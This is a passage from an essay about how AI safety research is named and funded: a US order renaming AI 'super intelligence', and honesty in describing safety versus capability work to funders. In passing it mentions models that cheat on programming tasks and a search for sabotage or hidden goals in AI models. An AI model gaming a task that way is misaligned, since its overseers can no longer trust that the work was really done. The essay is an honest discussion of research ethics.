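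In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials told it to work with companies on voluntary standards, test for national security risks and assess foreign AI systems, and it soon published tests of Chinese models. Dropping "safety" from the name did not rule out alignment research here either, since the center helped develop AI Forge.

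On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in.

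*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it could cover a spam filter. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

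The NSF now says it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s and spends more than $700 million a year on it. Someone who took this literally would think the United States had long run a huge program on AI far more capable than people. A researcher who studies how to control such systems now has to explain that "superintelligence" in their proposal does not mean ordinary software. Greenhouse researchers had a similar problem with the label "inadvertent modification", which tied them to rainmaking.

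California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same except for models close to superintelligence. If the government changes its vocabulary again, researchers who copied the current term into their proposals may have to rename work that hasn't changed.

### Overlap and misdescription

Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Researchers could also present safety work as product improvement to appeal to companies. Their motives might be better in the second case, but either way the funder could be paying for work it didn't agree to fund.

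Research that really serves two purposes isn't dishonest. An intelligence agency that pays for a way to find sabotage in AI models gets what it wanted, even if the researchers mainly hope to find hidden goals that nobody planted. James Arnold also got his Army grant for carbon-14 research honestly, because he had described the science openly.

Researchers would be dishonest if they promised a company fewer errors in its chatbot and then spent the money studying a failure that no existing chatbot has. Navy oceanographers joked about projects they had "painted blue" in roughly this way. A simple test of honesty is whether the funder would still pay after reading the researchers' private notes.

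Leaving something out is harder to judge. Researchers don't normally list all their motives in a proposal, and most funders wouldn't want them to. But an omission matters more when the funder would object to a likely result. If researchers expect a reliability study to show that a company should not release its next model, the company can fairly expect to be told that they would want to publish that finding. They can deal with much of the problem by agreeing on publication rights with the company before the work starts, without persuading it that superintelligence is dangerous.

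Researchers who need support can usually begin with failures that already happen, without concealing their concern about more capable systems. A proposal could start with models that cheat on programming tasks, then explain that the same behavior would be more dangerous in a more capable system. A skeptical funder can ignore the second part and still want the research. Some people might still defend concealment if the danger were great enough and nobody would fund the research under its own name.

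Openness also has practical advantages. A manager who doesn't know why a project exists can't defend the important part when money is short, and will probably keep whatever customers notice. New staff who have only heard about product quality may think the project is finished when complaints stop. And if one group is found to have misled a company, other alignment researchers may find it harder to get money or access to models.

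Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. Researchers could similarly explain in their proposals which results should improve the current product and which would matter only for later systems. The funder could then decide whether to pay for both, and the researchers would know early whether they needed other funding for the rest.
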